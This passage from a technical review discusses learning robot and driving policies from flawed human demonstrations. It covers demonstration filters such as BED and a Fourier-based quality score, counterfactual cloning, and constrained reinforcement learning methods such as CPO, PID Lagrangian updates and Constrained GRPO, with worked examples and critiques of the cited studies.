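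The study's main weakness is how it scores policies. For policies given exact positions, the team ran 50 test attempts at each of 40 points during training and reported the best result. This matters most for a dataset in which one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and the other tossing it out of the bin. An exact clone would succeed half the time. Plain cloning scored 64.0% and the version with memory 70.0%, but if a policy's true success rate were 50% at all 40 points, chance alone would raise its best score to about 65%. Comparisons between groups of operators are safer because every policy had the same advantage. Running 2,000 test attempts to choose a policy is impractical on a real robot, though. Choosing the last version instead, or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, lowered success by 10% to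 100% in relative terms.

### Mistakes by people new to robots

Sojib and Begum recruited 15 people aged 18 to 30 who had never worked with robots and had them steer an arm by tilting a phone. Twelve demonstrated Can, Square and a block-lifting task in simulation. Five taught a real arm to close a drawer and to move a spoon into a cup. The researchers then replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with flawed ones and trained the version of cloning with memory on the mixed set.

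The experiments covered three kinds of flawed demonstration: novices struggling but finishing the task, novices failing, and people failing on purpose, for example by picking up the spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table. In simulation, an expert recorded all the deliberate failures. The last column gives the success rate after an automatic filter removed demonstrations from the set containing novices' failures.

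| Task | Expert only | 20% slow successes | 20% novice failures | 20% deliberate failures | Novice failures, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift (simulated) | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% | 90% |
| Can (simulated) | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% | 67% |
| Square (simulated) | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% | 52% |
| Drawer (real) | 100% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Spoon (real) | 100% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 100% |

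Replacing a fifth of the demonstrations with the novice's failures cut success on Square from 57% to 23%, whereas losing a fifth of the successes would have cut it only to about 46%. Slow successes did nearly as much damage, so whether the novice finished made little difference. The wandering and repeated attempts in both kinds of recording probably caused the damage, since the expert's deliberate failures, which were smooth, did less harm in simulation.

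These results seem to conflict with robomimic, where poor demonstrations helped the same kind of policy. One difference is that Mandlekar and colleagues added poor demonstrations to good ones, while Sojib and Begum replaced good ones with poor ones. The novices may also have been much worse than robomimic's inexperienced operators. The effects on the real arm are large, but the paper reports them to only one decimal place, so they may rest on few trials.

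The filter, called BED, trains a policy and a weight for each demonstration at the same time. In its basic form it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_i w_i\,\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\big(\pi_\theta(s)-a\big)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i = m\,|D|,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the number of steps in demonstration $i$, $|D|$ is the number of demonstrations and $m$ is the share to keep. If the policy predicts a demonstration badly, training can reduce the total error by lowering that demonstration's weight. The condition on the sum prevents every weight from going to zero. In the tests with human data, another term penalised demonstrations whose path differed from the average path. Weights end up near 0 or 1, and BED discards the demonstrations with weights near 0. The method assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones and resemble one another more closely.

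Across the five tasks, BED missed 8 of 104 slow successes, 15 of 104 novice failures and 27 of 104 deliberate failures. Novice failures may have been easier to detect than deliberate ones partly because all the good demonstrations came from experts, so BED could distinguish the demonstrators as well as their mistakes. In these tests, the researchers set $m$ to the true share of good demonstrations, which would be unknown in practice. They also tested BED on Can without specifying this share, using sets of 150 demonstrations of which 10% to 40% were failures. BED missed zero to five failures per set and wrongly discarded two or three good demonstrations.

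Filtering recovered most of the lost performance. The remaining gap on Square (52% against 57%) may be partly due to the smaller number of training demonstrations.

### Human mistakes and artificial noise

For *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a robot arm in the lobby of a university building and asked 40 passers-by to pour a topping onto an ice cream by controlling the arm with a game controller. The researchers turned away anyone familiar with robots. Each participant had up to three minutes of practice and one attempt, and 34 of the 40 succeeded.

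Many of the participants' odd movements had a purpose. Fourteen shook the jar slightly to test the grip, and 17 poured out a little first to check that the jar was above the ice cream. One participant failed to pour the topping because of a bad grasp, returned the arm to its starting position and repeated the whole task. Like Sojib and Begum, Yu and colleagues conclude that random noise is a poor substitute for human error.

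The researchers didn't train a policy on these recordings, so we can't tell from the study how much such movements help or hurt. A policy cloned from them could have trouble. After a shake, the arm is back where it started, so a policy without memory has no record of the shake and may repeat it.

Participants also watched a replay of their own demonstration and rated how complete the task was, from 0 to 100, at ten points. A final rating below 90 identified every failed demonstration. Ordinary quality ratings can miss failures. In an online test, 18 people watched a tea-making robot that had dropped the cup at the start and rated its performance 91 on average at the end, while another 18 rated the task's completion at only 23. However, completion ratings barely reflect harm. When the robot let the cup fall onto the table instead of placing it carefully, but still finished the task, its average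 completion rating was 89, compared with 91.5 for a flawless run.

Learning algorithms can also rank differently on human and artificial data. Mandlekar and colleagues made a second set of flawed recordings for the Can task using partly trained reinforcement-learning agents. The offline reinforcement-learning algorithm BCQ beat plain cloning on these recordings by 75.3% to 64.7%, but lost to it on those from the mixed group of human operators, 62.7% to 86.0%.

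Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, found a similar contrast between simulated and human demonstrators in a game about landing a spacecraft. The simulated demonstrators averaged 113 points, and a policy cloned from their play averaged 164. Non-expert human players averaged 173, but the policy cloned from their play scored −75. The human version of the game used continuous controls, which may have made it harder to learn. Even so, a method's success with noisy artificial agents is weak evidence that it will work with people.

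### Keeping only the best or worst demonstrations

Shah and colleagues also varied the quality of the demonstrations directly, though only with artificial ones. For each of several simulated tasks, they took 100 recordings of an imperfect agent, sorted them by true return and kept the best or worst 90%, 80%, 70% or 60%. They trained three methods on each subset: their own, MinSubFI; T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations; and AIRL, which learns a reward under which the demonstrations score highly.

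As the demonstrations got worse, MinSubFI generally kept higher returns than the other two methods. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where T-REX did exceptionally well. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, both MinSubFI and T-REX outperformed the best demonstration even when trained on the worst subsets.

MinSubFI compares the learner's attempt $\xi$ with each demonstration $\tilde\xi$ on several hand-chosen costs, such as the lander's squared distance from the landing pad. For each cost $f_k$, the penalty is

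$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,[f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi)]+1\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the learner must do better. Suppose $\alpha_k$ is 0.1, the learner's cost is 40 and three demonstrations have costs of 20, 45 and 90. The penalties are 3, 0.5 and 0. The worst demonstration no longer affects training because the learner already beats it comfortably. In cloning, by contrast, every recorded step of that demonstration would still count.

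On the human landings, a version of MinSubFI that practises in the simulator averaged 193 points, the only score in the comparison above the players' own 173. However, the setting was easy because every flight had the same starting force and terrain, the learner had two million practice steps, and the researchers chose costs related to landing well. Shah and colleagues also point out that a learner can lower its total cost by ending the attempt early. In their example, a failed three-step attempt has a total cost of 30 and a successful one has a total cost of 60, so minimising cost favours the failure.

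### Scoring recordings without training a policy

BED and MinSubFI both need to train a policy to identify useful demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) proposes a score that takes about ten seconds to compute for a few hundred recordings, compared with five and six hours for two competing methods.

The score uses only the position of the robot's hand, $x(t)$, in three dimensions. A Fourier transform breaks the motion along each dimension into oscillations of different frequencies, and the score is the total power across all frequencies and dimensions. The researchers reason that jerky corrections add high-frequency power, so a low score should indicate a smooth demonstration.

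The formula doesn't quite do this. By a standard identity called Parseval's theorem, the total power of a recording with $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{\Omega}\lVert X(\Omega)\rVert^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so shuffling a smooth recording into a jerky one would leave its score unchanged. If two recordings cover similar positions and one lasts twice as long, the longer one scores about four times as high. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the score probably ranks demonstrations mainly by duration. The paper compares the score with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

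Even so, the filter worked well on demonstrations from novices. The tests used diffusion policies and 300 recordings per task from 15 non-experts. When the policies received exact object positions, discarding the worst-scoring half of the recordings raised success from 31% to 86% on Can and from 44% to 79% on Square. With camera images, success rose from 5% to 21% on Can and from 21% to 34% on Square. Filtering made much less difference on robomimic's mixed-operator data, where the change in success ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 2.

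The researchers also selected demonstrations using human quality labels. With exact positions, keeping the best-labelled half of the novices' recordings gave 71% on Can and 73% on Square, lower than the results from selecting by the automatic score. These labels are therefore an imperfect guide to a recording's value for training.

They then tried the score with five older adults at a retirement facility, four of whom were between 79 and 86 and one of whom didn't give an age. Each participant gave a robot arm 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The researchers used these to adapt $\pi_{0.5}$, an extensively pretrained, general-purpose robot policy. Without filtering, the five adapted policies opened the microwave in 15 of 100 attempts. After the researchers discarded 40% of each person's demonstrations, the total rose to 38. Every participant's policy improved, but two gained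 only one success in 20 attempts.

Neither experiment included a control that discarded the same share of demonstrations at random. Random removal is unlikely to explain a rise from 31% to 86%, but it could explain some of the difference in the much smaller microwave study. The score also doesn't measure whether the demonstrator succeeded, so filtering by it can keep a quick failure and discard a careful success.

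### Reinterpreting the recorded actions

Instead of discarding recordings, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* treats each recorded action as an approximate guide to what the teacher intended. For a recorded action $a$ in state $s$, let $C(s,a)$ be the set of all actions within a distance $\Delta$ of $a$. Training minimises the sum over all recorded steps of

$$-\sum_{a'\in C(s,a)}\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\log\pi(a'\mid s)$$

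where $\hat\pi$ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action within the set. It doesn't matter which one.

Suppose three operators move the wrench 8, 10 and 12 mm in almost the same state, and $\Delta$ is 3 mm. Any movement between 9 and 11 mm is within 3 mm of all three recordings, so a policy that confidently moves 10 mm gets the lowest loss on each. A flexible policy trained by ordinary cloning could fit the small differences between the three states and reproduce the operators' unsteadiness.

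The method can't correct an error that all the operators share. If they all push the wrench 10 mm too far, the right action is outside the 3 mm range. If they all push it 2 mm too far, the right action is within range, but the loss doesn't favour it over the demonstrated one.

The method is also sensitive to the choice of $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is zero, the method is ordinary cloning. If the range includes every possible action, any confident policy minimises the loss, even a useless one. In three simulated tasks with human demonstrations, as $\Delta$ increased, performance rose and then fell. The paper recommends starting with a low value and raising it gradually, which requires testing the policy several times.

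The main human experiment used the air hockey task with 20 participants, who each played for two minutes after a few minutes of practice. The researchers pooled the data and trained four methods on samples of between 200 and 3,200 recorded steps. In 50 tests of each method, the counterfactual method hit the puck more often than ordinary cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, and it needed less time per hit.

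The results with artificial noise depended on the type of error. The new method usually did best when the noise slightly altered every action. When most actions were correct and a few were random, another method, which favours the most common actions, sometimes did better, in line with the theory of noisy experts. All four methods used small networks with no memory, so the study doesn't show whether the approach would improve on cloning with memory, which already performed well on robomimic's mixed-operator data for the Can task.

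### Inferring skill from who gave the demonstration

BED relies on most demonstrations being good. Other methods avoid this by having someone label the bad ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) uses a record of who gave each demonstration, but no information about how skilled each person is.

The method assumes that all demonstrators draw from the same pools of good and bad behaviour, in different proportions. Suppose operator A acts well 90% of the time and operator B 10% of the time, and both supply the same amount of data. A classifier that predicts who produced each recorded step will assign A a probability of 90% for a good step and 10% for a bad one, so its predictions separate good steps from bad ones. If both operators were equally skilled, it would assign A 50% for every step, and its predictions could not separate them.

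The classifier doesn't need a majority of good data. If A acts well 15% of the time and B 5%, the probability that A produced a good step is 75%, compared with about 47% for a bad one:

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.05}=0.75 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.85}{0.85+0.95}\approx 0.47$$

Training starts with random guesses of each person's skill, which is unknown. It uses these guesses to estimate how likely each step is to be good, re-estimates each person's skill from the share of their steps that look good, and repeats. This can sort the steps correctly but swap the "good" and "bad" labels, so the method queries an expert about a few steps. Pan and colleagues say a single query is enough. The resulting scores then serve as the reward for reinforcement learning, and training keeps adjusting them as the learner collects new experience.

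The experiments tested the method on simulated control tasks under two conditions. The demonstrators' shares of good behaviour ranged from 10% to 90% in the first and from 5% to 15% in the second. In both, the method reportedly outperformed its rivals and did about as well as methods trained only on the good data.

The researchers fixed the shares of good behaviour themselves, so this evidence is about synthetic errors. Human operators also differ in style. If one approaches the hook from the left and another from the right, a classifier can tell them apart even when both work perfectly, and the method may treat the difference in style as a difference in skill.

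### Good parts of bad demonstrations

In three of the six failures in the ice cream study, the participant picked up the jar successfully but dropped it on the way to the ice cream. Deleting those recordings would also remove three usable grasps.

In their poster on curating non-expert demonstrations, Sojib and colleagues therefore add a second stage to BED. It divides demonstrations into subtasks and learns the typical features of each. It then measures how far each segment lies from the norm, relative to how much good segments usually vary, and marks the most distant ones as bad. They report that this consistently reduces the number of bad examples the filter misses. An unusual segment isn't necessarily bad, though. A participant who shakes the jar to test the grip could look abnormal if few others do.

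Shah and colleagues tested two versions of MinSubFI that compare short segments of behaviour, so that a good segment of a poor demonstration can still influence the learner. In most tasks with artificial demonstrations, these versions did about as well as the one that compares whole attempts. With human demonstrations of the landing task, they averaged 6 and −76 points, while the whole-attempt version averaged 193. A segment can look good on its own but leave the lander in a position that makes landing hard.

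## Constrained optimisation with a sparse cost

Constrained optimisation lets a designer set how often a policy may cause harm, whereas filters and weights only determine which recordings the policy learns from. It limits the average harm in the policy's own attempts, so it also covers harm that nobody demonstrated, such as the collision that results from averaging two good routes around a hook.

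### The formal problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* is an ordinary decision problem with two additions, a cost function and a budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the aim as

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the budget. A task can have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

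The simplest cost function marks an event. It equals 1 on the step where the event happens and 0 on every other step. If an episode can incur this cost at most once, and there is no discounting, the total for an episode is either 1 or 0. The expected total is then the probability of the event:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] = 1\cdot P(\text{event}) + 0\cdot\big(1-P(\text{event})\big) = P(\text{event})$$

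A budget of 0.05 allows the event in one episode out of 20 on average.

Discounting breaks this link because a dent adds less to the total the later it happens. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a dent 300 steps into the task adds 0.74. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds 0.05, so a policy could dent the frame late in every attempt and stay within the budget. Some methods therefore apply the budget to undiscounted totals.

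If the event can happen several times in an attempt, the budget limits the average number of events per attempt. In the earlier example of the dented frame, 10% of the demonstrations and 19% of the clone's attempts contained a dent, but both averaged 0.2 dents, so both would satisfy a budget of 0.2. A designer who cares whether an attempt causes any damage should count only the first dent in each attempt.

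With a sparse reward, such as one point for hanging the wrench, a learner that never succeeds gets no information about what to try. A sparse cost doesn't cause this problem, because the desired value is zero and a learner that never causes the penalised event needs no further information. But when the learner does cause a collision, it receives only a single 1 at the moment of impact. The learner can't tell from this signal which earlier movement made the collision unavoidable.

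A cost can also be sparse when bad demonstrations are common. If every driver in a dataset ran one red light during a two-minute trip, the cost would still be zero on all but one of the 2,400 steps in each recording. Sojib and Begum's filter, by contrast, relies on good demonstrations outnumbering bad ones.

### One round of training

The usual way to handle the constraint is to combine return and cost in a single expression, the *Lagrangian*:

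$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\pi)-d\big],\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Training maximises this expression over policies and minimises it over the multiplier $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r_t - \lambda c_t$ as the reward. The budget affects the policy only by changing $\lambda$.

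Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe a typical algorithm. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the return and the average total cost $\hat J_C$. Many methods also train two predictors, one for future reward and one for future cost. Stooke and colleagues keep these separate because $\lambda$ may change quickly, which would make a prediction of the combined signal out of date.
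3. Update the policy in the direction $\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla J - \lambda\nabla J_C\big)$. This makes actions more probable if they led to more return than expected and less probable if they led to more cost. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ prevents a large multiplier from causing huge steps.
4. Update the multiplier: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_C - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate.

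With a budget of 5% and a learning rate of 10, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.7 if 12 of 100 episodes contain the event and falls by 0.3 if only two do. Some versions, including the one by Stooke and colleagues, update $\lambda$ before the policy.

### A driver who runs red lights

Suppose 100 people each meet a red light, and 30 drive through it. The policy has one decision to make, and runs the light with probability $p$. Cloning by maximum likelihood maximises

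$$0.3\log p + 0.7\log(1-p)$$

which is largest at $p = 0.3$, so the clone runs 30% of red lights.

Now let running the light cost 1. Subtracting a penalty $\lambda p$ from the objective and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.3}{p}-\frac{0.7}{1-p} = \frac{0.3-p}{p(1-p)}$$

With a fixed penalty of 1, the solution is $p = 1-\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 16%. A designer who chose that penalty would have no obvious reason to expect that rate. With a constraint, the designer chooses the rate instead of the penalty. For a 5% budget, the formula gives a multiplier of about 5.3.

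The multiplier update can find this value without the formula. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and the learning rate is 20, the first update uses the clone's rate of running red lights, 30%. That exceeds the 5% budget by 0.25, so $\lambda$ rises to $20 \times 0.25 = 5$. A policy retrained with that multiplier runs 5.2% of red lights, and later rounds slowly bring the rate down to the budget.

A hand-set penalty of 5.3 would give the same policy on these data. But if the share of bad drivers changed, the same penalty would give a different rate:

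| Demonstrators who run the light | Clone | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5.3 | Multiplier for a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5.0% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 37% | 10.5% | 11.6 |

A hand-set penalty is even harder to choose when the objective is return, as with the earlier penalty for each dent. Suppose running the light saves time worth 2 points of return. The best policy then always runs the light if the penalty is below 2 and never runs it if the penalty is above 2. At exactly 2, every rate of running the light is equally good, so no fixed penalty reliably produces a rate of 5%.

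Achiam and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred a massive cost. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward. Their constrained method found a workable trade-off automatically.

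A policy trained by maximum likelihood cannot meet a budget of zero, because the log-likelihood is negative infinity if the policy gives a recorded action zero probability. The multiplier must be about 29 for a 1% rate and about 299 for 0.1%, and no finite multiplier brings the rate to zero.

If the designer knows which 30 drivers ran the light, a simpler remedy is to delete their recordings, so that the clone learns to always stop. A constraint is more useful when a recording contains a lot of good driving besides the bad act, or when the learner itself causes the harm. For example, a clone of the 70 careful drivers can still drift into the junction through its own errors, which a cost on the learner's driving can fix but deleting recordings can't.

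### Constrained Policy Optimization

The policy may violate the constraint many times before the multiplier converges to the right value. Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the budget. This is difficult because nobody knows the cost of a new policy until it runs.

Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates this cost from the old policy's episodes. Let the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$ be the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the old policy $\pi_k$, compared with following $\pi_k$ throughout. Let $A(s,a)$ be the same quantity for reward. The next policy solves

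$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

These averages use states from the old policy and actions from the new one. The last condition limits the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each update, regardless of how far the policy has moved from the demonstrator.

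The estimate does not account for the different states a new policy visits. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such estimates are first-order approximations, so they are accurate for small changes to the policy and less accurate for larger ones.

Achiam and colleagues proved how large the resulting error can be:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

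Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the allowed excess is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If an event incurs a cost of 1 and can happen at most once per episode, its expected total cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007. The guarantee is a reason to keep updates small, but it is too loose to certify a 5% limit on red lights.

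A more conservative version of the update keeps the cost within the budget at every step, provided the first policy is already within it. However, its steps are too small to be practical, and a clone that runs 30% of red lights would start out over a 5% budget. If no policy within reach of the next update appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost, without regard to reward.

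CPO can also make a sparse cost less sparse. It trains a model to predict the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and adds this prediction to the cost. The cost then rises before the learner enters an unsafe state, and the constraint becomes stricter. In the experiments, this addition generally kept the original cost closer to its limit, although CPO came close without it.

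On simulated robots, CPO held the cost near the limit for most of training. The multiplier method usually finished within the limit but exceeded it earlier in training. On the circle task, the multiplier method looked safe until around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce return.

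Later comparisons are less favourable to CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite a test on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. In *Safe CoR*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues ran CPO on one of these tasks and measured an average cost of 43, above the limit of 25.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

The Lagrange multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too high, and the cost falls well below the limit. The multiplier declines until the policy starts breaking the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Convergence proofs for these methods usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, which allows many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect.

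Control engineers know this pattern from controllers that respond only to accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues borrowed the standard solution, which adds two terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

$\Delta$ is the current violation $\hat J_C - d$. $I$ is the running sum of violations, which can't fall below zero. $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight these three terms, respectively, and the ordinary multiplier uses only the $I$ term.

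The first term makes the penalty respond immediately to a violation and drop as soon as the violation shrinks. The last term can raise the penalty before a violation occurs. For example, if the rate of red-light running climbs from 1% to 4% under a 5% budget, the last term raises the penalty even though the running sum doesn't grow.

In a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the first term damped most of the oscillation at four different cost limits. Raising the learning rate of the ordinary multiplier also removed the oscillation, but the penalty swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Adding the last term removed the overshoot.

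The scale of the reward causes a separate problem. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct Lagrange multiplier 10 times larger, so a learning rate that suited the old scale now adjusts the multiplier too slowly. When Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, learning went almost identically whether they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10.

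Temporary constraint violations may do no damage during training in a simulator. Oscillation still matters, because whether the final policy satisfies the constraint can depend on when training stops.

### Limits expressed as rates

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to any attempt that contains an unwanted event, so designers can state each limit as a percentage of attempts, as in the red-light example. The paper combines such costs with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning large language models.

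Instead of training a predictor of future reward, GRPO samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each by how many standard deviations its return is above or below the group's average. The paper shows that adding a cost to this method can go wrong if training combines reward and cost before standardising them.

In a group of eight attempts, the rewards might have a standard deviation of 0.05, while a single attempt that runs a red light gives the cost a standard deviation of 0.33. With weights of 0.9 on reward and 0.1 on cost, the designer would expect reward to have nine times as much influence as cost. If training adds the two signals before standardising the sum, the ratio of their influence is instead 0.045 to 0.033, or about 4 to 3. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the sum, which alters the effect of every other signal.

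Constrained GRPO standardises each signal separately before applying the weights, which restores the ratio of 9 to 1. It also gives violations a larger score when they are rare. The single violation in the group of eight is 2.6 standard deviations above the average cost, but if half the group had run the light, each violation would be only one standard deviation above it. The update is therefore no longer the exact gradient of the original Lagrangian, as stated in the paper. A group with no violations provides no learning signal about the cost.

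The researchers first compared the two versions in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low. The limit on the rate of each was 1%. Combining the signals before standardising them pushed both rates close to zero early in training and made learning less stable. Standardising the signals before combining them let both rates rise towards their limits.

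Their driving experiment is closer to the problem of flawed imitation, because training started from a policy fine-tuned on recordings of human drivers. The constraints limited at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction to 1% of scenes each. The main results on real, difficult scenes were:

| Training after imitation | Stayed in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress score | Overall score |
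|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal hand-set weights | 66.1% | 90.8% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-set weights chosen from the first policy's faults | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| Multiplier method with reward and cost predictors | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Both constrained methods improved on the imitation policy, while both sets of manually chosen weights made it less safe. The second set gave 80% of the weight to staying in the drivable area, yet the resulting policy left that area more often than the imitation policy did. The methods in these rows all standardise each signal first, except the last, which doesn't use GRPO.

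Even so, the policy trained with Constrained GRPO left the drivable area in 7.2% of scenes, against a limit of 1%, and in 17% of artificial scenes that tested recovery from mistakes. It also made less progress along the route than the imitation policy and drove less like the human in the recording. The experiment shows that a constraint can repair an imitation policy's behaviour, but the researchers didn't identify any bad human driving in the data. Many of the imitation policy's faults may have been imitation errors.

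Setting an attempt's reward to zero for any violation worked worse than constraining the violation rates. GRPO training with this reward gave an overall score of 0.612, below that of the imitation policy. An attempt that leaves the road and one that also causes a crash both earn zero, so training can't favour the better one.

Constrained GRPO also helped on school mathematics problems, where the objective was short answers and correctness was a constraint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 257 tokens per answer and got 88.7% right, while a rival method without constraints cut answers to an average of 127 tokens but got only 76.8% right.

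### Imitation under a known cost

The driving experiment supplied a reward as well as a cost. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can measure cost but has no reward, only demonstrations. They set the budget to the experts' own average cost:

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_E)$$

The three methods build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the learner's actions from the expert's and rewards the learner for actions the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The first method adds a cost weighted by an ordinary multiplier. The second adjusts the multiplier further using data held out from each batch. The third has no multiplier. It improves the imitation when the cost is within the budget and reduces the cost when it isn't.

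The researchers tested all three on 12 simulated tasks with 10 expert recordings each. The table gives the return as a percentage of the experts' return, followed by the cost in excess of theirs, for four of the tasks:

| Task (experts' cost) | Cloning | GAIL | Ordinary multiplier | Adjusted multiplier | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals (51) | 81%, 0 | 95%, 7 | 94%, 10 | 95%, 0 | 87%, 0 |
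| Car robot, pressing buttons (197) | 57%, 0.1 | 61%, 18 | 58%, 1 | 52%, 13 | 42%, 0 |
| Running robot, limit on large actions (548) | 71%, 393 | 95%, 392 | 44%, 0 | 81%, 0 | 53%, 0 |
| Walking robot, speed limit (130) | 99%, 14 | 99%, 10 | 99%, 1 | 99%, 2 | 97%, 0 |

GAIL exceeded the experts' cost on all 12 tasks. The ordinary multiplier exceeded it on seven, the adjusted multiplier on six and switching on five, usually by much less than GAIL did. The benefit was largest for the running robot, where the adjusted multiplier removed an excess cost of 392 while keeping 81% of the experts' return.

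These costs are frequent. In the button task, the experts incurred a cost on about a fifth of the 1,000 steps in an episode, so the learner had many more examples of cost than it would have with rare collisions. The experts were also agents already trained under a cost constraint.

Using the experts' average as the budget makes the method unsuitable for correcting bad demonstrators. In the red-light example, the budget would be 30%, which the clone already meets. The constraint stops the learner from causing more harm than the experts, but a designer who wants less harm has to choose a lower budget.

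Kwon and colleagues came closer to learning from unsafe demonstrators. They used one expert that pursued reward with little or no regard for safety and another that put safety first. Their method scores each of the learner's states between 0 and 1, with values above 0.5 for states closer to the reward expert's. Training adds a tenth of this score to the reward and a hundredth to the cost, so imitating the reward expert increases the reward but also uses a little of the cost budget.

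The score has a weakness. It measures the root mean square distance from a state to all of an expert's states, and

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2 = \lVert s-\bar s\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert s_i-\bar s\rVert^2$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the expert's states. The last term is the same for every $s$, so the score depends only on the distance to the average state. If the expert passes on both sides of an obstacle, the average state may lie inside it.

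In a driving simulator, the reward expert averaged 25.6 violations per episode and reached its destination in 97% of tests. The safe expert averaged 9.1 violations but arrived in only 62%. Adding both experts to OffTRC, a constrained method, cut its violations from 23.3 to 8.9 with almost no change in its success rate. Violations fell less with CPO, from 16.0 to 13.7. With a third method, SDAC, violations barely changed and the success rate fell from 17% to 2%.

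The paper's abstract reports 39% better performance and 88% fewer violations on a real wheeled robot. Those figures match SDAC's results, where average cost fell from 113 to 58 but remained above the limit of 25. CPO's result was more convincing, with cost falling from 36 to 13 and reward nearly doubling. Each real-robot result comes from three training runs.

These comparisons add good and bad demonstrations together, so they don't isolate the effect of the unsafe expert. One further test gives limited evidence of that effect. Adding the score only to the reward, which encourages the learner to resemble the unsafe expert, improved performance but raised cost. Adding it only to the cost improved both. Encouraging resemblance to the unsafe expert probably did some harm, and penalising it helped.

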